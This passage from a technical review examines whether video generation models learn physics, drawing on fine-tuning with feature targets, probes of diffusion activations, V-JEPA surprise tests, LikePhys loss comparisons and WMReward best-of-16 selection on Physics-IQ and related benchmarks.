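The study includes a control that most others lack, a model fine-tuned on the same videos without the added target. The original 2-billion-parameter version of CogVideoX got a physics score of 25.6. After fine-tuning, it scored 23.2 with the denoising loss alone and 29.7 with the added target. The 5-billion-parameter version went from 32.3 to 40.1 with the added target, but that comparison is with the original model rather than a fine-tuned control.

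These scores are percentages of clips that an automatic judge accepted as physically plausible, for 344 prompts. With one clip per prompt, 6.5 points is about 22 clips. If the two sets of results were independent, this difference would be just under two standard errors, so it could plausibly be due to chance. The judge may also make mistakes. On a second benchmark, the smaller model's score rose from 68.0 to 72.5, but the judge was VideoPhy2-AutoEval, which had rejected most of the real laboratory recordings in Morpheus.

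Zhang, Liao and colleagues report no separate score for visual quality. The closest measure is agreement with the prompt, which scored 63.6 with the denoising loss alone and 64.2 with the added target. In a variant that cropped the videos before passing them to the encoder, the physics score rose to 32.0 but agreement with the prompt fell to 54.7.

Features from VideoMAEv2, which belongs to a family of encoders that learn by filling in hidden pixels, raised the physics score to 29.7. Features from V-JEPA, which learns by predicting features, raised it only to 24.7. The encoders also differ in size and training videos, so the gap may not come from their objectives. But the result suggests that training on pixels can produce features that are useful for physics, even if a generator trained on pixels doesn't make good use of them.

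### A separate place for the forecast

*World Models Need a Physical Registry* describes a more extensive change, in which a frozen V-JEPA model forecasts the features of later frames from the first frame. The generator receives this forecast as eight extra groups of tokens, called the registry, and processes them together with the video. An additional loss term trains the registry to match the actual features of the training video, while the denoising loss on the video stays the same.

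The researchers tested the parts of this design on the 2-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 2.5. The table gives Physics-IQ Verified scores.

| Further training | Image-to-video | Multiframe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.4 |
| Denoising loss only | 41.3 | 46.4 |
| Feature target for the video tokens, no registry | 41.8 | 46.9 |
| Registry without a feature target | 45.0 | 50.3 |
| Registry with a feature target | 51.2 | 55.1 |

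The last two rows differ only in the objective, and the added target adds 6.2 points from one frame and 4.8 from several. Without a registry, a feature target adds only 0.5 points, which is less than the variation between runs. An added objective therefore seems to help much more when the network has a separate place to store the forecast.

However, these scores are weak evidence of how the models perform on unfamiliar scenes. The further training used the centre-camera videos of all 66 Physics-IQ experiments, and the test used the left and right views of the same experiments. The training data therefore already showed each outcome from another angle, which probably explains why ordinary training added about 10 points. The first row averages all three views, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

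In a fairer test, the researchers trained four generators on 212,100 other clips (about 375 hours), none of them from Physics-IQ. They also tested the generators on *WorldModelBench* (2025), in which an automatic judge checks each clip for violations of five physical laws, such as objects floating or passing through each other, and separately rates the quality of the frames and the motion. The Physics-IQ Verified scores are for image-to-video generation without expanded prompts.

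| Model | Physics-IQ Verified | Laws obeyed, out of 5 | Visual quality, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 30.2 → 36.0 | 4.50 → 4.82 | 1.43 → 1.81 |
| Cosmos 2.5 (2B) | 30.7 → 33.7 | 4.43 → 4.54 | 1.55 → 1.58 |
| Wan 2.2 (14B) | 32.2 → 38.4 | 4.45 → 4.53 | 1.60 → 1.60 |
| Wan 2.2 (5B) | 27.7 → 29.2 | 4.35 → 4.50 | 1.57 → 1.68 |

Every model improved on Physics-IQ Verified, but the gains combine the effects of new footage, a new target, a new input and more computation. The registry makes each denoising step 55% to 67% slower in the two Cosmos models the researchers timed.

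They tested the effects of the registry and the new footage separately only on the smaller Wan model, which has the smallest gain in the table. Ordinary training on the same clips never raised its score by more than 1.25 points and ended 0.15 points above the start, so new footage alone did little for this model. The version with the registry was at least 1.98 points ahead at all eight checkpoints. This comparison doesn't show whether the benefit came from the feature target or from the forecast that the registry supplies.

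Blanking out the forecast during generation cut Cosmos 3 Nano's score from 36.0 to 16.8, far below the original model's score, so it had come to depend on the forecast. The larger Wan model's score fell only from 38.4 to 35.9, which is still 3.7 points higher than before the training. More than half of its gain must therefore have come from something else, which could be the footage, the feature target or both.

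Visual quality rose clearly only for Cosmos 3 Nano, which also had the largest gain in laws obeyed. The two ratings overlap, because an object that deforms for no reason lowers both. The larger Wan model gained the most on Physics-IQ Verified, 6.2 points, while its visual quality stayed at 1.60. Part of that gain could come from colours or lighting closer to the reference video, which raise the MSE part of the score but might not affect the judge's quality rating.

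## What trained models represent, and what better selection recovers

If a ball in a generated video hangs in mid-air, the model may have learned nothing about falling, or it may have learned something that doesn't show in the finished clip. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases without retraining the models. They measure how a model responds to possible and impossible events, read its internal activations, or generate many clips and keep the best one.

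### Surprise at impossible events

The strongest evidence against pixel prediction comes from a method psychologists use with infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to V-JEPA, the latent-prediction model that follows LeCun's argument against predicting pixels, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*.

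V-JEPA consists of an encoder E, which turns video into features, and a predictor P, which fills in the features of hidden parts. To measure surprise, the researchers give the model the opening frames of a clip and compare its forecast with what follows:

surprise = ‖P(E(opening frames)) − E′(later frames)‖₁

E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of features. The test uses pairs of clips that match except for one impossible event. The model gets a pair right if its surprise is higher for the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%. The model is not trained on the task.

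V-JEPA identified the impossible clip in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a set of computer-rendered scenes in which objects may vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which also cover events such as falling and support. VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in hidden pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. The language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers asked directly which clip was impossible, also did only slightly better than untrained networks.

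V-JEPA did better on some physical properties than others. A smaller version scored 98.1% on whether an object has enough support, compared with 58.4% for untrained networks, and 74.9% on gravity in GRASP, compared with 55.3%. It did not significantly outperform untrained networks on solidity or collisions. A version trained on only 128 hours of instructional videos still got more than 70% of IntPhys pairs right for every property.

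Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in a learned feature space is key to these results. But VideoMAEv2, the only pixel-prediction model they tested, was trained on different videos and doesn't generate video. They say their results don't rule out that pixel prediction could lead to an understanding of physics.

Measuring surprise in pixels also puts VideoMAEv2 at a disadvantage. Suppose a model correctly expects a ball to come out from behind a screen but gets its speed slightly wrong. With the ball from the earlier example, the possible clip then has 402 wrong pixels, while the impossible clip, in which the ball never comes out, has only 201, so measured surprise is higher for the possible clip. An error measured in features can avoid this if the features change only a little when the ball moves a little.

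### Reading a generator's activations

Parsa Esmati, Somjit Nath and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result when they studied actual generators. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, they looked for signs of physical plausibility inside three diffusion models: Wan (1.3 billion parameters), CogVideoX (2 billion) and LTX-Video (2 billion).

A generator normally starts from noise, so the researchers first had to find the internal states that correspond to an existing clip. They encoded the clip as a latent and ran the denoising process backwards in 100 steps until they reached noise. At each step, they recorded the activations of each block, or layer, of the network. They then averaged each block's activations over the whole clip. Finally, they trained a linear probe on 60% of the clips to tell possible from impossible ones, and tested it on the remaining 40%.

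Probes on Wan at the halfway point between noise and clean video were right for 81.27% of clips from IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.36% for probes on V-JEPA 2 ViT-L. Both figures are averages over all the blocks in each network, and Wan's best block reached 88.9%. All three generators beat both tested sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE.

Probes on the latents did no better than guessing, even though, as noted earlier, the latents must contain the information. A probe can miss it when features are averaged over time. For example, a probe might have to classify four clips of a screen. In one possible clip, a ball is visible before and after it passes behind the screen, and in the other there is no ball. In the two impossible clips, the ball is visible only before or only after. If the features of each moment depend only on that moment, the averages for the two possible clips add up to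 the same total as those for the two impossible ones. No linear probe on those averages can then classify all four clips correctly, even if the latents show the ball clearly.

The probes' success on the network's activations therefore implies that the model combines what is visible at different times. This could reflect knowledge that objects persist, or a more general check that the end of a clip matches its beginning, which a model also needs to keep a wall the same colour.

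The same method worked poorly on IntPhys 2, a harder test with photorealistic scenes, moving cameras and more complicated occlusions. Every model scored between about 55% and 68%. The generators were roughly level with V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, and LTX-Video did better than Wan. Wan's ten-point lead therefore seems to depend on the simpler benchmarks.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers. V-JEPA scored 98% on choosing between two matched clips, while V-JEPA 2 scored 71% on the harder task of judging each clip alone. When the probing study also used pairs, the generators matched or exceeded the other models.

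A probe learns from labelled examples of possible and impossible clips, while measuring surprise requires no labels. A high probe score shows that a model's activations contain information that helps distinguish the two kinds of clip, but a high score on the surprise test shows that the model's own forecasts already match possible events better than impossible ones. Garrido and colleagues' test also uses V-JEPA's predictor, which makes the forecasts, whereas a probe on the encoder leaves the predictor out.

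Averaging over all blocks also affects the comparison. According to French Tech Journal's *interpreting physics in video world models*, Sonia Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 begins to separate possible from impossible events about a third of the way through the network. The blocks before that point lower its average, and early blocks lower the generators' averages too, so the ranking depends partly on how early the signal appears in each model.

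The type of probe can even reverse the ranking. *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compares linear probes with attentive probes, which are small networks that can relate different moments and parts of a clip. It uses IntPhys 2 and Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), which pairs similar-looking clips that have opposite correct answers. A model gets an IntPhys 2 scene right only if both physically possible clips score higher than both impossible ones, and an MVP pair right only if both answers are correct.

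| Test and probe | Guessing | V-JEPA (three versions) | VideoMAE | LTX-Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2, linear | 17% | 35–51% | 35% | 49% |
| IntPhys 2, attentive | 17% | 57–67% | 59% | 47% |
| MVP, linear | 25% | 44–49% | 38% | 50% |
| MVP, attentive | 25% | 93–94% | 92% | 84% |

The generator LTX-Video matches the best version of V-JEPA with linear probes but falls behind with attentive probes. The apparent tie may overstate LTX-Video's performance, because each figure comes from the best layer. The researchers tested LTX-Video at ten noise levels as well as four depths, so it had ten times as many chances to score well by luck. The IntPhys 2 figures are also imprecise, since the test has only 51 scenes and a single scene makes the difference between 49% and 51%.

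It isn't obvious whether a linear or an attentive probe is fairer. A linear probe on averaged activations misses anything that depends on where or when a feature occurs. An attentive probe can find such patterns, but its success may partly reflect what the probe itself learned. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue for linear probes because powerful ones can confound what a model learned in training with what the probe adds.

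Punzo and colleagues also shuffled the frames to check whether the answers depended on the order of events. On MVP, shuffling cut the scores of intermediate-strength probes by 39% to 61%. On IntPhys 2, the score of an attentive probe on V-JEPA did not change. The researchers suspect that this probe relied on biases in the dataset, but some physical violations can still be detected after shuffling. For example, if an object changes shape during a clip, both shapes are still visible in the shuffled frames.

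VideoMAE learned by reconstructing pixels, yet it reaches 92% on MVP, almost as high as V-JEPA. Training on pixels therefore doesn't prevent a model from representing the differences that MVP measures. V-JEPA's advantage may be mainly that this information is easier to extract from its predictions.

### Information that generation may not use

A probe can find information that has little effect on what a model generates. To test for an effect, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* regenerated 180 possible scenes with Wan, adding random noise to the output of one of the model's 30 blocks at a time. It then ran each new clip backwards through the model and used the probe to rate the clip's plausibility.

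Noise in the first nine blocks lowered the rating most, with the largest drops around blocks 3 to 5. But the probe detects plausibility best from block 22. The researchers suggest that the network establishes physical structure early and that this structure becomes easy to detect only later. A simpler explanation is that noise in an early block disturbs every later one, so it damages the whole picture, including the physics. Measuring how much the same noise harms the look of the clip would help distinguish these explanations.

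The generators' activations also contain quantitative information about motion, beyond a yes-or-no signal. In Kang and colleagues' simulated videos of a thrown ball, a linear formula recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly from all three generators' activations. It explained 88% of the variation in starting velocity with Wan and at least 99% with the other two. This shows that the models accurately encode the motion in a video they are given, but not that they can continue it. Kang and colleagues' own generators failed to do so outside their training range.

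Recognising an impossible event is also easier than avoiding one, because even a noisy version of an existing clip contains traces of the whole event. In generation, the first steps have to determine what will happen before there is any event to check. The probes on real clips still work at high noise levels, but that noise comes from running the generation process backwards from a finished clip, so it effectively encodes the clip.

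The signal also depends on how many steps are used to run the process backwards. With 20 steps instead of 100, the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, although Wan could still reproduce the clip from the resulting noise with only mild loss of quality. The researchers take this as evidence that the physical information lies in the exact path from noise to video. The larger errors of a coarser calculation might instead be hiding a weak signal.

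### What a generator's own loss prefers

A generator has a denoising loss instead of a predictor like V-JEPA's, and this loss is related to the probability the model assigns to a clip. In *LikePhys*, Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) used it to test generators without training a probe. They rendered pairs of clips with the same objects, textures, lighting and camera angle. One clip obeyed the laws of physics and the other deliberately broke them, for example by showing a ball that bounces too high. They added the same noise to both clips and compared the losses. The model makes an error when the loss for the physically correct clip is at least as high as the loss for the other.

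The test has twelve scenarios and covers twelve generators. The table gives the average error for six of the generators, along with their results on three of the scenarios. A model with no preference would have an error of 50%.

| Model | Average error, all scenarios | Pendulum | Waving cloth | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | 43.6% | 21.7% | 77.1% | 68.0% |
| Wan 2.1 (14B) | 43.8% | 13.3% | 34.3% | 64.0% |
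| LTX-Video | 44.7% | 68.3% | 48.6% | 40.0% |
| Wan 2.1 (1.3B) | 48.0% | 20.0% | 32.9% | 78.0% |
| CogVideoX (2B) | 48.2% | 63.3% | 81.4% | 40.0% |
| AnimateDiff | 60.8% | 51.7% | 78.6% | 44.0% |

The best model prefers the lawful clip only 56% of the time on average, but results vary widely between scenarios. The larger Wan model prefers the lawful clip in 87% of pendulum pairs, but it prefers the unlawful clip in half of the twelve scenarios.

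A lack of physical knowledge can't explain an error of 80%, because a model that had learned nothing about how cloth moves should be wrong about half the time. Some other difference between the clips must be affecting the loss. Yuan and colleagues kept the appearance of the objects the same, but a violation can change how much moves or how much detail is visible, and a clip with less motion or detail is usually easier to denoise. If this effect can produce very high errors, it can also produce some of the low ones, so an error of 13% on the pendulum isn't clear evidence that a model has learned the physics.

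Yuan and colleagues report that the errors agree well with human preferences and tend to fall as models get larger. Wan fits this trend, with an error of 48.0% for the smaller model and 43.8% for the larger. CogVideoX doesn't, since its 5-billion-parameter version has a higher error (49.8%) than the smaller one (48.2%).

Wan 1.3B, CogVideoX 2B and LTX-Video are also the models in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*. Probes on their activations classified more than 71% of clips correctly, but their losses are lower for the lawful clip in only 52% to 55% of LikePhys pairs. The two tests use different clips, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if the activations contain information about physical errors that has little effect on a loss that mostly measures pixel error.

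### Choosing among many candidates

If a generator sometimes produces lawful clips, a good judge could pick them out without any retraining. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, tested this with a method called WMReward, which uses V-JEPA 2 as the judge:

1. The generator produces 16 candidate clips from different random noise.
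2. A window of 16 frames slides along each clip. V-JEPA 2 receives the first eight frames in the window and predicts the features of the other eight.
3. The program compares this forecast with the features of the frames that the generator actually produced. The surprise is 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction.
4. The program averages the surprise over all windows and keeps the clip with the lowest value.

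V-JEPA 2 can also steer a clip while the generator is producing it. At regular intervals during denoising, the program estimates what the finished clip will look like, calculates which small change to the noisy latent would reduce the surprise, and makes that change. This requires access to the generator's internal calculations, which OpenAI doesn't provide for Sora 2.

The table gives scores on the original Physics-IQ benchmark. The last model, vLDM, is a diffusion generator with 5 billion parameters.

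| Generator | Unmodified | Steering only | Best of 16 | Steering and best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magi-1, multiframe | 55.2 | 55.0 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| Magi-1, image-to-video | 29.8 | 29.8 | 36.6 | 36.3 |
| Sora 2, image-to-video | 42.3 | – | 46.4 | – |
| Wan 2.2, image-to-video | 38.3 | – | 44.4 | – |
| vLDM, image-to-video | 27.8 | 27.9 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

The combined method won the Physics-IQ challenge at the 2025 International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) with an official score of 62.64, compared with 62.0 in the researchers' own evaluation.

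Selection accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Steering alone changes the score by at most 0.2 points. Adding steering to selection changes the score by +1.7, −0.3 and +0.5 points in the three cases. These changes are within the variation between runs that Rädsch and colleagues measured for other generators.

The method takes a lot of computation. One unmodified Magi-1 clip takes 266 seconds on eight H200 processors. Sixteen candidates take 16 times as much computation, and steering multiplies that by five. Generating the 16 steered candidates for a single five-second clip one after another would take almost six hours. A smaller search captures much of the benefit, since vLDM scored 31.9 with four candidates and 32.9 with 16. A developer can also shift the extra computation from generation to training. *Predictive Structure Improves Video Diffusion Dynamics* uses a frozen world model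 to guide a generator's further training, much like the added training targets discussed earlier.

### Effects on viewers' judgements and visual quality

Five annotators compared the Magi-1 clips made with and without WMReward on Physics-IQ, giving 198 judgements, with ties allowed. The study reports that WMReward won 54.9% of comparisons on physics with ties excluded, and 58.7% with each tie counted as half a win. These figures can't both be right as described, because counting ties as half a win must move a result towards 50%. The labels have probably been swapped, in which case the lead is a little under two standard errors and could still be due to chance.

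The preference was stronger for clips made from text prompts. With the labels corrected, viewers who had a preference chose the WMReward version of Magi-1's clips 69.6% of the time for physics and 66.7% of the time for visual quality.

Selecting for low surprise therefore didn't make the clips look worse to viewers. VBench's measures hardly changed on Physics-IQ. For Magi-1, image quality went from 69.07 to 69.25 and aesthetic quality from 47.05 to 46.94. The method improved the clips' physical correctness without much change in these scores, which is further evidence that the scores measure something else.

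On text prompts, selection raised the share of Magi-1 clips that an automatic judge passed for physics from 25.0% to 33.1%, but the share it judged to follow the prompt fell from 54.4% to 44.8%. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues point out that V-JEPA 2 is not given the prompt. Another possible explanation is that a clip in which little happens is easy to predict, so selection favours clips that leave out part of the requested action. VBench's consistency scores rose on these prompts, which fits this explanation. But viewers rated Magi-1's clips almost equally on following the prompt with and without selection.

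### Whether the physics comes from the generator or the judge

WMReward's results could mean that the generator already produces physically correct clips, though often not in a single random sample, or that V-JEPA 2 supplies information about physics that the generator lacks.

The failure of steering alone supports the first reading. In the best-of-16 version without steering, every clip comes from the unmodified generator, and V-JEPA 2 only selects among them. Choosing one clip out of 16 adds at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, far too little to describe how a liquid spreads or a row of dominoes falls, so the generator must have produced that motion itself.

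Selection can work even when physically correct clips are uncommon. If one clip in 20 is correct, a set of 16 contains at least one correct clip 56% of the time. If one in five is correct, the figure is 97%. A generator that usually gets an event wrong can therefore look much more capable when a perfect judge picks its best clip, and each estimate of its ability depends on how many attempts it gets.

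Extra attempts don't improve the score without the right model to choose among them, however, which supports the second reading. When the researchers had other models choose among 16 multiframe Magi-1 clips, the score fell slightly, from 55.2 to 54.7 with VideoMAE's pixel error and to 54.4 with Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts video. V-JEPA 2 selects better clips than these models do, and nothing in the generator's normal sampling makes that selection.

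The judge may also raise the score without correcting any physics. Physics-IQ compares each clip only with the filmed outcome, and V-JEPA 2 scores the most predictable outcome highest. When a still frame allows several physically lawful continuations, choosing the most typical one will match the footage more often. For Magi-1's image-to-video clips, selection barely changed the spatial IoU (0.252 to 0.253) but raised the spatiotemporal IoU from 0.146 to 0.239. Motion in the selected clips was located about as accurately as before but timed more accurately, and a still frame often doesn't determine timing.

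Multiframe clips are a better test because their opening frames show the motion. Selection still adds 5.1 points on these clips, so choosing typical timing when a single frame is ambiguous probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The evidence fits a combination of the two readings, in which the generator produces physically lawful motion and V-JEPA 2 recognises it.

A score of 60 is still far below 100, and the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the generator and how much from V-JEPA 2. The generator may never get some events right in 16 attempts, and V-JEPA 2 may overlook good clips of others. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues say V-JEPA 2 captures weight and friction only to a limited extent, and Garrido and colleagues found that the original V-JEPA performed close to chance on collisions. These weaknesses could matter here because more than half of the Physics-IQ experiments concern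 solid mechanics. Scoring all 16 candidates against the real footage and keeping the best would show the highest score that perfect selection could reach with the same generator.

Replacing V-JEPA 2 with a probe on the generator's own activations would test whether the generator itself encodes the information needed to detect its mistakes. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* suggests using such signals to guide generation. If selecting clips with the probe worked as well as selecting them with V-JEPA 2, the generator would already contain most of that information, and the mistakes would come from a sampling procedure that doesn't use it.
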